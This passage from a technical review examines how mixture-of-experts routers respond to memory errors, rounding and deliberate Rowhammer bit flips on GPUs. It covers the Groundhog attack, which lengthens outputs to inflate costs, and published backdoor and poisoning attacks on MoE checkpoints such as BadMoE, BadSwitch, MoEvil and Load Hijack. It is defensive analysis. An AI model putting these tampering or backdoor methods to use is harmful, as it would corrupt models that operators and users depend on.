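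Several groups replied that the test was too strict or too arbitrary. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, required a power law only in the limit of very high degrees, and found that 49% of the undirected networks in their own collection qualified. They compare requiring a pure power law to expecting Newton's laws to give clean results in a world with friction, and note that even preferential attachment doesn't produce a pure one. van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, describe an extreme case in which changing "at least 50%" to "more than 50%" in the definition reclassifies every network from scale-free to not scale-free. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that power laws can be real but hard to detect in networks of limited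 size. In March 2026, *Activity constraints and the emergence of non-scale-free networks* still described Broido and Clauset's categories as contested.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, sees one camp that treats scale-free networks as ideal objects of infinite size and another that treats them as finite objects in the real world. Holme endorses the view that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters much more than whether it is exactly a power law. This seems right for vulnerability, since the formula for random removal depends only on κ, and the invented network above had just two kinds of node and no power law. The rarity of perfect power laws therefore barely weakens the argument about hubs. The engineers' objection is more serious because it concerns what hubs do in a working system.

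### When the connections survive and the service fails

Electricity grids allow a direct test of whether damage to connections predicts damage to function. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. For each failure, they calculated two measures based only on connections. They also calculated the size of the resulting blackout, using a model of how power flows and how overloaded lines switch off.

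The choice of targets still mattered. Losing the 10 nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for 10 random nodes and 5% for 10 low-traffic nodes. But which attack was worst depended on the measure. Attacking the nodes that lay on the most shortest paths was worst by path length, attacking those with the most links was worst by loss of connection to generators, and attacking those that carried the most power was worst by blackout size.

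For individual failures, the loss of connection to generators was a poor predictor of blackout size, with a correlation of 0.48 across all the simulations. Many failures that cut less than 10% of these connections caused very large blackouts. After a failure, power reroutes according to the laws of physics and can overload lines far from the original fault. The loss of connections gives only a rough minimum for the size of the blackout.

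### A router is an unusual hub

In a drawing of one mixture-of-experts layer, the router looks like a hub. It has a link to every expert, 8 in Mixtral and 896 in Kimi K3, while each expert might link only to the router. But the formula for surviving random losses doesn't apply here, because it is for large networks with random links and a layer's wiring is fixed. Drawn this way, a layer with 128 experts is a star with κ = 64.5, and the formula wrongly predicts that it will survive random losses of up to 98% of its nodes. A star falls apart as soon as it loses its centre, which would happen half the time if half the nodes were removed at random.

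The drawing is also misleading about what flows along the links. A hub passes traffic on, so removing it cuts every route through it. A router chooses the experts, and the system then sends the token's hidden state directly to them rather than through the router.

Tampering with a router misdirects tokens without disconnecting anything. An altered router still selects *k* experts, and its mixing weights still add up to 1, so the token receives a complete output from the wrong experts. Lowering one expert's score so far that no token reaches it comes closest to disconnection, but even then the next expert in the ranking takes its place. In Doyle and colleagues' terms, a tampered router "fails on", meaning that it keeps running but does the wrong thing. It also lacks the Internet's main protection, because an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer has no feedback that would let it detect a bad choice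 and try another expert.

A model has no single central router either. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own, and all the routers in a model choose from the same number of experts, so their connection counts have no heavy tail of a few dominant nodes. An attacker who alters one router in DeepSeek-V3 directly controls 1 selection in 58, though the effects can spread to later layers. Balancing methods used in training also discourage hubs among the experts by spreading tokens evenly across them.

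Much of the computation bypasses the router. Attention weights and shared experts process every token, whichever experts the router selects. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the residual path also carries the results of earlier layers past a layer whose output is useless.

Because of these bypasses, a token reaches the end of the model no matter what its routers do, so tampering with a router does no damage by any measure of connectivity. Yet in the experiment described earlier, selecting experts at random ruined a model's predictions. This is a more extreme version of the power grid example, because the model lost much of its function while every connection stayed intact. The residual path can even make the damage worse, since it carries a wrong output to all the later layers just as it would a right one.

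Traffic is a better reason than connectivity for calling the router a hub. In the grid simulations, losing high-traffic nodes did the most damage, and the router is used for every token. But so are attention weights and shared experts, and a few individual weights outside the router can be critical too.

One part of the theory does carry over, and it doesn't depend on power laws or giant components. A system whose parts differ greatly in importance can tolerate many random faults, which mostly hit its most numerous parts, and still be vulnerable to an attacker who targets the most important ones. A mixture-of-experts model could easily be such a system, because only about 22 of a million random bit flips spread evenly over Mixtral would land in a router.

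Network theory shows that this combination is possible, but not that routers have it. The harm from losing a hub in a network follows from its links, while the harm from altering a router depends on the routing margins, how differently the experts behave, and how much a wrong output disrupts later layers. Researchers have to measure these three factors in actual models.

These thresholds do not apply to routers. The 3% for the Internet map, the 75% for κ = 5 and the 98% for κ = 50 are the fractions of nodes that must be removed for the giant component to disappear. An attack on a router removes no nodes, and a model has no giant component. The model's performance can decline gradually as scores shift, or suddenly when they cross a routing margin. The theory of hubs does not give the share of a router's weights that an attacker would have to change.

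## What random memory errors in a router do

A flipped bit in a router changes one weight, which contributes to one expert's score. The effect depends mostly on the routing margin. In the four-expert layer described earlier, the scores were 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.2, and the layer kept the top two. An error that adds 0.15 to the third score raises it to 1.65, so the third expert replaces the second and supplies 41% of the output. The same error in the fourth score raises it to 0.35, which is still last, so the output does not change.

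The swap turns 0.60 E₁(h) + 0.40 E₂(h) into 0.59 E₁(h) + 0.41 E₃(h). The first expert's share hardly changes, so the output changes by roughly 0.4 times the difference between E₃(h) and E₂(h). The swap is harmless if E₂ and E₃ produce nearly the same result for this token.

The score error also varies between tokens. An error of δ in the weight that multiplies entry *j* of the hidden state shifts the expert's score by δhⱼ, so one damaged weight can raise the score for one token, lower it for another, and barely change it when hⱼ is close to zero. The weight stays damaged until someone reloads the model.

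Real margins are often narrower than the 0.1 in the example. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured them in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in OLMoE, a smaller model that uses 8 of 64 experts. The median margin in raw score was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62% to 79% of selections had a margin below 0.1.

Routing decisions with narrow margins change first. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that began to diverge only because of rounding. At the 16th training step, the 10% of routing decisions with the smallest margins had changed 65 to 130 times as often as the rest. The differences then spread everywhere. The runs became different models of similar quality, but their experts could adapt during training, unlike those in a finished model.

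### How much a swapped expert matters

In *HDA-MoE*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied swaps because their system deliberately sends some tokens to less busy experts. In four models, including Mixtral, they replaced one chosen expert with one that had narrowly missed selection, then compared the layer's output before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.949 when the replaced expert was not the top choice. Replacing the top choice changed the output more.

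Part of that similarity arises because the other chosen experts stay in place. If eight experts had equal mixing weights and unrelated outputs of equal length, swapping one would still leave a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. A similarity of 0.949 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and two outputs of equal length at that angle differ by about 32% of their length, which is not negligible. The result is good evidence that a layer's output stays roughly the same after a swap near the margin, but much weaker evidence that the experts themselves are alike.

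Mixtral was more sensitive than the other three models, which makes sense because it uses only two experts per token. *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) reports average scores of 0.41 to 0.48 for Mixtral's top expert and 0.17 to 0.20 for its second. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are roughly 0.7 and 0.3, so swapping out the second expert replaces about 30% of the mixture.

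*HDA-MoE* also reports results for whole models with adjusted routing. Mixtral solved about 64% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 63.2% with its original routing. Yet on ordinary text its most likely next token matched the original model's only about 88% of the time. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the match ranged from 73% to 87%, again with little change in benchmark scores. Counting changed tokens therefore overstates the harm, because a rerouted model often produces different text that is about as good.

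This tolerance has a limit. In the experiment described earlier, sampling experts according to the router's own probabilities raised perplexity by 310%. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that the top 8 of 256 experts in that model hold only 18% of the router's probability. Random sampling therefore replaces most of the chosen experts, often with ones ranked far lower. The experiment did this in all 40 layers at once, whereas one damaged router weight directly affects only one expert in one layer.

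### Why exponent bits matter most

How far the damaged score moves depends on which bit flipped. Most models store weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation:

value = ± (1 + f) × 2^(e − b)

One bit gives the sign, a few bits give the exponent *e*, the rest give the fraction *f*, and *b* is a fixed offset. Language models commonly use bfloat16, which has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, or float16, which has 5 and 10. A flip in the fraction alters the number's digits. A flip in the exponent multiplies or divides the whole number, by 2 for the lowest exponent bit, 4 for the next, then 16, 256 and so on. For an ordinary weight of 0.02, the results are:

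| Bit that flips | New value in bfloat16 | New value in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 1,311 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00008 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0201 | 0.01999 |

If the matching entry of the hidden state is 1, every flip in the table except the one in the second row changes the expert's score by 0.04 or less. That is below the median margin in Felicio's two models, so it would not change most selections. A flip in the highest exponent bit changes the score by more than any margin. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, so the flip always increases the weight's magnitude.

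The router then chooses the affected expert for every token where the damaged weight and the hidden-state entry have the same sign, and for no others. In a router that uses softmax, that expert also gets nearly all the mixing weight, so the other chosen experts contribute almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3's sigmoid should reduce this effect, because no score can exceed 1. In the four-expert example, the third expert would get a mixing weight of 0.53, and the first would get 0.47.

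Experiments on dense models support the point about exponents. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the intermediate results of Phi-3.5-mini while it answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 62.8% when they flipped the highest exponent bit and at least 80.5% when they flipped a bit in any other position. They rank integers as the most tolerant format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Integers do well because they have no exponent.

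Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, often as integers, which makes the model more tolerant of bit flips. But Felicio notes that quantisation tools in use leave the router in bfloat16, the format that tolerates flips worst. A compressed mixture-of-experts model may therefore have experts that tolerate flips fairly well and a router that does not.

### Memory errors confined to the router

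Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, tested router errors on their own. They used a mixture-of-experts version of Llama-3.2 that has 18.4 billion weights and runs two of eight experts for each token. Before each translation from German to English, they picked a router weight at random and flipped two of its bits. Afterwards they restored it. They chose double flips because error-correcting memory repairs single ones. (A caption calls these computation faults, but the text describes memory faults.)

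The selection of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and in 47.4% of those at least one output token also changed, so about 37% of all router errors altered the translation. On average, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by 2.1%, and chrF++, a similar measure based largely on character sequences, fell by 1.8%.

Errors could change at least one selection in 78.6% of trials even if most flips are too small to matter, because a single translation involves a great many selections. With 1,000 independent selections per trial, an error would need to change only 1 in 650 of them, on average, to produce that figure. A rate that low would also help explain why the translations suffered so little.

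The losses look typical of memory errors. In the paper's main tests, where faults hit other layers of dense models, performance fell by 2.28% on average, and by 3.2% on tasks that involve writing text. These averages cover different models and tasks and include computation errors as well as memory errors, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a random router error does more harm than a random error elsewhere. Sun and colleagues conclude that routers "must be explicitly protected", but their data support this only by showing that router errors reach the output.

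The choice of model is another reason for caution. The model is one person's upload to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. PromptLayer's catalogue entry, *Llama-3.2-8X3B-MOE-Dark-Champion-Instruct-uncensored-abliterated-18.4B-GGUF*, describes it as a combination of eight Llama-3.2 3B models. Experts from such closely related models may be unusually similar, so swapping them may do unusually little harm. Nobody has tested whether this explains the result.

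### Mixture-of-experts models compared with dense ones

Huang and colleagues looked at Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft released in the same series as the dense Phi-3.5-mini. They flipped one random bit at a time in the weights and measured accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions mentioned above. The mixture lost less accuracy in all four comparisons:

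| Task | When the error occurred | Points lost by dense model | Points lost by mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | While reading the prompt | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC | While producing the first token | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ | While reading the prompt | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ | While producing the first token | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The paper's explanation is that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on these tasks, so many flips landed in weights the model was not using. The two models were about equally robust to errors in computation.

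Sun and colleagues found the opposite on ARC, where their mixture did slightly worse than its dense counterpart. It did better at translation and at answering questions about a passage. They argue that a multiple-choice question requires only one pass over the whole prompt. About a quarter of its tokens go through any given expert, and if that expert is damaged, the error spreads from those tokens to all the others and changes later routing choices. When a model writes a longer answer, it processes one new token at a time, and most of these miss the damaged expert. (A damaged router gets no such relief, because every new token passes through it.)

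The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which is right about ARC. One used double bit flips and a model assembled from existing models, and the other used single bit flips and a model from a major developer. Both results mostly reflect errors in experts and attention weights, because random flips rarely land in a router.

Huang and colleagues call routers "highly sensitive" and warn that a single error could cause severe damage, but they give no figures for errors confined to the router. They describe the finding as consistent with the study by Sun and colleagues, which found an average loss of about 2%.

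Both descriptions could be true if router errors are usually harmless and occasionally disastrous. Two random flips in a 16-bit number include the highest exponent bit in one case out of eight. If those cases did all the damage in the translation test, each would have lowered the BLEU score by about 17% on average. The dense models behaved rather like this on maths problems. Under memory errors, 13.28% of their outputs, or close to one in eight, were repeated or meaningless tokens, and flips in the fraction bits never caused such output.

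The low average could also be due to similarity between the experts in the Llama mixture, or to the choice of task. A translation with a few odd words still scores well, while a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. The layer may matter too. Huang and colleagues found that computation errors in the last three or four layers of dense models did the most harm, because few layers remained to correct them. An early router error can be corrected by more layers, but it can also affect more of the routers that follow. Publishing the loss from each router error, sorted by bit and layer, would settle most of these questions.

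### Small errors from rounding

Unlike memory errors, which are rare, rounding errors happen all the time. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) points out that ordinary changes, such as handling a different number of requests at once, can alter the order or method of calculation. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which experts a router selects.

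Quantisation causes larger errors, and Felicio used it to measure how much routing contributes. With the routers left in bfloat16, compressing the other weights to 4 bits altered the hidden states enough to change the selected experts in 40% to 57% of layer-token combinations. Felicio then ran the compressed models again with the original models' router scores, which restored the original selections and mixing weights. That undid only 7% to 15% of the changes in predicted tokens, and the rest came directly from the compressed weights.

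With 8-bit weights, restoring the scores undid 48% to 66% of the changes, though exact ties between scores may account for part of this. Gentler compression does less direct damage, so changes in routing make up a larger share of the damage that remains. A router can therefore amplify errors that would otherwise barely affect the output. But in the 4-bit result, about half of the model's expert selections changed, and most of the change in its output still came from something else.

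When quantisation changes which experts a router selects, the experts that drop out mostly still rank near the cutoff. *EAC-MoE* (2025) examined a DeepSeek model that uses 6 of 64 experts, after compressing it to 2 bits, which is an extreme setting. Of the experts that dropped out of the top 6, 95.9% still ranked in the top 16.

All these errors reach the router through the hidden state. *FP8-RL* (2026) tested lower precision in the router itself, using Qwen3-30B-A3B. In this kind of reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another learns from them, and the two should assign the same probabilities to each token. Storing the router in an 8-bit floating-point format produced the largest mismatch between them, especially early in training. Using 16 bits reduced the mismatch, and using 32 bits reduced it only slightly more.

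This result supports leaving routers out of 8-bit compression, but it provides little evidence about single memory errors, because rounding to 8 bits changes nearly every router weight by up to about 6%, while a bit flip changes one weight, possibly by an enormous factor. The experiment also measured how closely two programs agreed, which doesn't establish whether the answers were better.

### The odds of hitting a router

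About one in 44,500 of Mixtral's weights is in a router, so if every bit is equally likely to flip, about one random flip in 44,500 hits a router. About one in 713,000 hits the highest exponent bit of a router weight. If an operator ran 1,000 copies of the model and each had one uncorrected flip a year (a rate invented for illustration), a flip would hit a router about once every 44 years.

A random memory error is more likely to hit the router in a model with many narrow experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the chance is about 1 in 2,400. Compression can also raise the chance. If Mixtral's router weights stay at 16 bits while its other weights are compressed to 4 bits each, the router holds about four times its usual share of the bits, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11,000.

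Even if we leave out idle experts and count only the weights that Mixtral uses for a given token, the router's share is just 0.008%, or about 1 in 12,000. A flip in an idle expert stays in memory, so it can still affect a later token that needs that expert.

Random flips rarely land in the router, so routers could account for much of the damage only if a flip there did far more harm than one elsewhere. If a random flip in Mixtral's router did 100 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the router would still cause only about 0.2% of the total. To cause half, a router flip would have to be about 44,500 times as harmful. The translation results suggest a ratio closer to one, so an operator worried only about accidents would gain little by adding checksums to the router alone. These odds don't apply to an attacker who can choose which bit to flip.

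## What deliberately chosen bit flips in a router do

The danger of deliberately flipping bits in a router depends on what the flips do to the model and whether an attacker can make them in real hardware.

### From ordinary memory to graphics cards

Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014. In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan published the Bit-Flip Attack, which searches for the few weight bits that destroy a neural network's accuracy when flipped. Studies of this kind usually make the flips in software and assume that an attacker could flip any bit. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists attacks in which researchers used real Rowhammer flips against models. These attacks degraded networks in ordinary memory, planted a backdoor with a single flip, and got language models in graphics memory to ignore their safety training. None of the listed attacks targeted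 a router.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended bit-flip attacks to graphics processors, which run most language models. In *GPUHammer*, they flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models to below 1%. They assumed that the card's error correction, which would have repaired all eight flips, was off. On the GPUHammer website, they report no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server processor with a different kind of memory.

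Three more attacks followed in the spring of 2026. GDDRHammer and GeForge used bit flips on graphics cards to take control of the whole computer (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did the same on an A6000, again with error correction off.

In August, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported in *GPUThor* that they had produced between 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards of the same generation (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 per gigabyte in GPUHammer. They found none on the other cards they tried, which included newer models and one with server memory. These counts are also for cards with error correction off.

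They then switched error correction on, but only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to do so. In four banks of memory, which took about a day each to attack, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair. Each of these errors stopped every program on the card. They also caused one error that the card repaired incorrectly without reporting an error. Both kinds let them take over the host computer, though the detected kind worked only if a common protection was off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the attack succeeds with error correction on for all four cards, but the result covers only the A6000. NVIDIA nevertheless advises operators not to rely on error correction alone, according to OSG (2026), a shared computing network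 for researchers.

(Chris Lin of the University of Toronto is the first author of GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. The Groundhog study is by a different Lin.)

### An attack that keeps a model writing

The Groundhog study by Lin and colleagues is the most direct test of chosen bit flips in a router. The attacker rents time on the victim's server and wants to make the model's answers longer without making them obviously wrong. Many services charge by the token, so longer answers cost customers more. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack.

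A language model finishes an answer by producing a special end marker. Lin and colleagues found that some experts were active far more often at that point than during the rest of the answer. When they flipped a few router bits so that the router seldom selected those experts, the models often kept generating text until they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. The extra text was mostly repetition. For example, with such experts switched off, Mixtral correctly labelled a film review as negative and then wrote the same sentence over and over.

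The researchers tested bit flips on Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B. A narrow version of the attack targeted two to six experts in one layer, and a broad version targeted 16 to 40 experts across the model. In the three models whose routers have no biases, they flipped three bits per expert, so the narrow version took 6 to 18 flips and the broad version took 48 to 120.

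For two more models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, they only switched experts off by hand. On ten small programming tasks, the broad version made a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-Next use every step it was allowed and write six to seven times as much planning text. The narrow version had no consistent effect.

### What the headline number measures

The study's abstract gives an average increase in output of 5,912%. That figure also comes from switching experts off by hand, with no bits flipped. It is the plain average of 16 results, one for each combination of four models and four tasks. Two of those results account for 70% of the total, and the median is about 2,000%.

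When Lin and colleagues flipped bits to target the same experts, the median increase in answer length was only 78%. The average increase was about 8,060%, even higher than the headline figure, but 99% of it came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the other three models, the average increase was 99%, or about double the length. The broad version had a median increase of about 510%.

These percentages also depend heavily on how long the normal answer is. A one-token answer that runs to the limit has grown by 102,300%, while a 100-token answer that does the same has grown by 924%. The largest result for bit flips, 87,300%, means an answer 874 times as long as usual, which the limit allows only if the usual answer is about one token. (The paper's introduction gives the maximum as 87 times, apparently a slip.)

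The reported increase also depends on the method of averaging. The main results average the percentage increases of individual answers, so a few very short answers can dominate. For Phi-3.5-MoE with 16 experts switched off, this gives an increase of 29,900% on a task that sorts news articles by topic. In a separate test of the broad attack on the same model and task, the average answer grew from 47 to 497 tokens, or by 946%. That is still a serious problem for whoever pays for the answers, but it is far less than 29,900%. Raising the token limit from 512 to 4,096 also raised the increase on film reviews from 666% to 5,662%.

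The table shows what the bit flips did on two of the four tasks. In each accuracy column, the first figure is for the unaltered model.

| Model | Experts targeted | Extra length, news topics | Accuracy, news topics | Extra length, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 202% | 84% → 84% | 110% | 81% → 89% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 2,510% | 84% → 80% | 4,990% | 81% → 92% |
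| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 526% | 86% → 80% | 42% | 86% → 83% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 131% | 86% → 75% | 21% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 38,400% | 81% → 38% | 87,300% | 92% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 46,400% | 81% → 16% | 44,400% | 92% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 16% | 80% → 80% | 17% | 94% → 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 556% | 80% → 79% | 468% | 94% → 88% |

The effect varies greatly between models, and targeting more experts does not always increase it. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the broad version lengthened answers less than the narrow one on both tasks. The GPT-OSS results for bit flips match those for switching experts off by hand to the last digit. They should match if the flips excluded exactly the same experts, because the models always output their most likely next token.

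### The comparison with other weights

Lin and colleagues included one control, switching off 50 experts at random. This alone lengthened Mixtral's answers on news topics by 685%, more than three times the effect of the narrow bit flips. Some of the lengthening is therefore a general effect of damaging the model. But 50 experts are a fifth of Mixtral's 256, and across all the models and tasks the median increase from random removal was only about 24%. It also matters which experts a router stops using, since switching off just two chosen experts in Mixtral lengthened the same answers by 2,180%.

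That supports the premise that the router has concentrated control, at least over when an answer ends. It also shows that the worst-case damage can be far greater than the average. Random double flips in the router of the Llama mixture described earlier lowered translation scores by about 2%, while 18 chosen flips in DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router almost eliminated its ability to classify film reviews. The models and tasks differ, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

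The second premise remains untested, because the study did not flip the same number of equally carefully chosen bits in other components. It also did not compare the chosen router flips with random flips in the router. As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have made the comparison with other components.

Lin and colleagues searched only the router because testing every bit in a model with billions of weights would take too much computation. The router's small size makes it a practical target, since an attacker can examine every candidate bit, but the most damaging bits may be elsewhere. In GPUHammer, one flip ruined each of five image-recognition models, none of which has a router.

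### Would an operator notice?

The evidence that the attack can go unnoticed is strongest for Mixtral. The broad version made Mixtral's answers 26 to 51 times as long on the two tasks in the table, while accuracy fell by four points on one and rose by eleven on the other. An operator who checked only accuracy would see little wrong. The damage was uneven even in Mixtral, since the narrow version barely changed the length of conversation summaries but cut their overlap with human summaries from 0.36 to 0.10.

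In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by contrast, answers lengthened the most, but the model also stopped working properly. The broad version of the attack raised its perplexity from between 1 and 2 to as much as 5.3 million, which any routine test would catch. The study's largest effects therefore come from the model in which the attack is easiest to detect.

Lin and colleagues take low perplexity in most of the other cases as a sign that the text stayed coherent. This is weak evidence, because a sentence that repeats indefinitely is very predictable and so also has low perplexity. Accuracy can also stay high despite such repetition if the test scores only the label and not the hundreds of repeated words after it.

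A bigger problem for the attacker is that the attack aims to make answers longer, and a service that charges by the token already measures their length. In the separate test of Phi-3.5-MoE, at least 96% of normal answers ended on their own, compared with 30% to 53% of answers under attack. An operator who tracked that share would notice the drop. Flips that lengthen answers by 16%, like the narrow version in GPT-OSS, could pass as ordinary variation, but they do much less harm. For this attack, the fourth premise holds only if the operator monitors quality but not length.

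### Could an attacker make these flips?

Lin and colleagues list the lack of a hardware demonstration as a limitation of the study. They ran the models on A100 server processors, a type on which the GPUHammer team saw no bit flips.

*GPUThor* makes the necessary flips look more feasible. It reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction off, or roughly one bit in 75,000. That is higher than the one in 100,000 assumed in the earlier discussion of access. At GPUThor's rate, Mixtral's router would contain about 220 bits that can flip, compared with an expected 0.03 at GPUHammer's rate. The usable number would be lower, because whether a cell flips also depends on the data in and around it.

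If only a couple of hundred bits out of 17 million can be flipped, the particular bits an attacker needs are unlikely to be among them. If each wanted bit independently has a 1 in 75,000 chance of being in a cell that flips, two specific bits would both be available once in 5.6 billion cases. Attackers can improve these odds if they can influence where the model sits in memory, as the GPUHammer team did for a single flip, but each additional bit must also be in a flippable cell. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) also calls single flips more realistic because they may be easier to achieve than several. The Groundhog attack needs at least six flips in the models without router biases.

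Error correction makes these odds much worse for an attacker. It repairs isolated flips, and most of the errors it can't repair stop the card, which also stops the model. A silent change to the router would require the kind of error that occurred once in GPUThor's four-day test. But *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

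The vulnerable cards also have too little memory for the largest models. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fill about 30 A6000 cards, and models of that scale normally run on server processors with a different kind of memory. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 15.7 billion weights, would fit on one A6000. If a service spreads a model over several processors, flips might reach only one of several copies of the router. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around this, but they did not test it.

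Studies of bit flips in other parts of a language-model service have the same gap. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) studied stored intermediate results that many requests share, and noted that nobody had physically reached a specific block of them with Rowhammer. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, declined a report of this weakness because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Reaching a specific set of router bits is a similar problem. For the third premise, there is therefore good evidence that bits can be flipped on certain graphics cards, but none that a chosen set can be flipped in a router.

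An attacker who can flip bits on these cards may have better options than targeting a router. GPUBreach used bit flips to gain write access to all of the card's memory, including other users' data. It then changed one instruction in a shared mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights. GPUThor took control of the computer in about a minute on each of the four cards with error correction off. An attacker with that much control can rewrite the entire model and has no reason to look for six specific bits in a router. Flipping chosen router bits would make sense mainly on a system that blocks such a takeover but leaves the model's weights exposed.

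## Poisoned and backdoored routers in published models

Whoever releases a checkpoint can rewrite any weight in it, so a malicious publisher can alter a router without a hardware fault. The difficulty is hiding the change, because the altered model has to pass its users' tests and still misbehave when the attacker wants it to. Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to this kind of attack because they run only part of the network for each token.

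In a dense model, every layer applies all its weights to every token, so a change that serves one input tends to disturb others. In a mixture-of-experts layer, an attacker can alter a few experts so that expert *i* produces Eᵢ(h) + Δᵢ(h) instead of Eᵢ(h). If the router makes the same choices as before, the layer's output changes by

Δy = Σ gᵢ Δᵢ(h)

where the sum runs only over altered experts that the router chose for that token. If it chose none of them, the output doesn't change at all, however drastic the alteration. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, derive this formula and point out that the mixing weights of the altered experts limit the alteration's direct effect. Larger mixing weights make a bigger effect possible, but they don't determine what the effect is.

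Rare use alone does not hide an altered expert well. If a router sends it 3 tokens in 1,000, a 500-token text has about a 78% chance of including at least one token that reaches it. To stay hidden, the expert must also behave almost normally when the trigger is absent.

### Five attacks with different targets

Five published attacks exploit the routing of mixture-of-experts models, but they assume different kinds of access. BadMoE, by Wang and colleagues, assumes a malicious publisher. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes BadSwitch, in which the attacker trains the model on poisoned data and also changes how it routes inputs that contain the trigger. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) describes an attack on image-recognition models that requires only the ability to alter some of the training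 images and their labels.

*MOEVIL*, by Kim, Na and colleagues, presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2025, describes an attack on developers who build a mixture-of-experts model by combining several published models. The attacker publishes one of those models and has no access to the mixture or its router. In *Load Hijack*, published in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues altered only a checkpoint's router.

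| Attack | What the attacker changed | Models | Result | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Two experts in one layer, and attention | Mixtral, OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE | Chosen output for 62% to 100% of triggered inputs | At most 0.7 points lower on the target tasks |
| BadSwitch | Weights, through retraining, and the routing rule for triggered inputs | Switch Transformer, Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeekMoE | Chosen output for 53% to 100% of triggered inputs | From 23 points higher to 41 points lower |
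| BadPatches | Training images and labels | V-MoE, E³, ViMoE, pMoE | Chosen label for 19% to 98% of triggered images, with one training image in 1,000 poisoned | 0.7 to 3.1 points lower at the most effective poisoning rates |
| MoEvil | One expert, before the mixture existed | Mixtures of Llama or Qwen models | Harmfulness score up from 0.58 to 79.42 (Llama) | Less than 1% lower on the expert's own task |
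| Load Hijack | The router | Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE | 92% to 96% of triggered assignments sent to chosen experts | Up to 3.9 points lower |

The four attacks that control a model's output all involve the experts, either directly or through training. Load Hijack, the only attack in the table that changes just the router, controls where the computation runs rather than what the model writes.

Two papers disagree about whether BadMoE tampers with the router. Zhang and colleagues describe it as poisoning the router together with the experts, but Wang and colleagues, who developed BadMoE, state that they left the router's weights unchanged. BadMoE therefore shows that an attacker can exploit a router without tampering with it.

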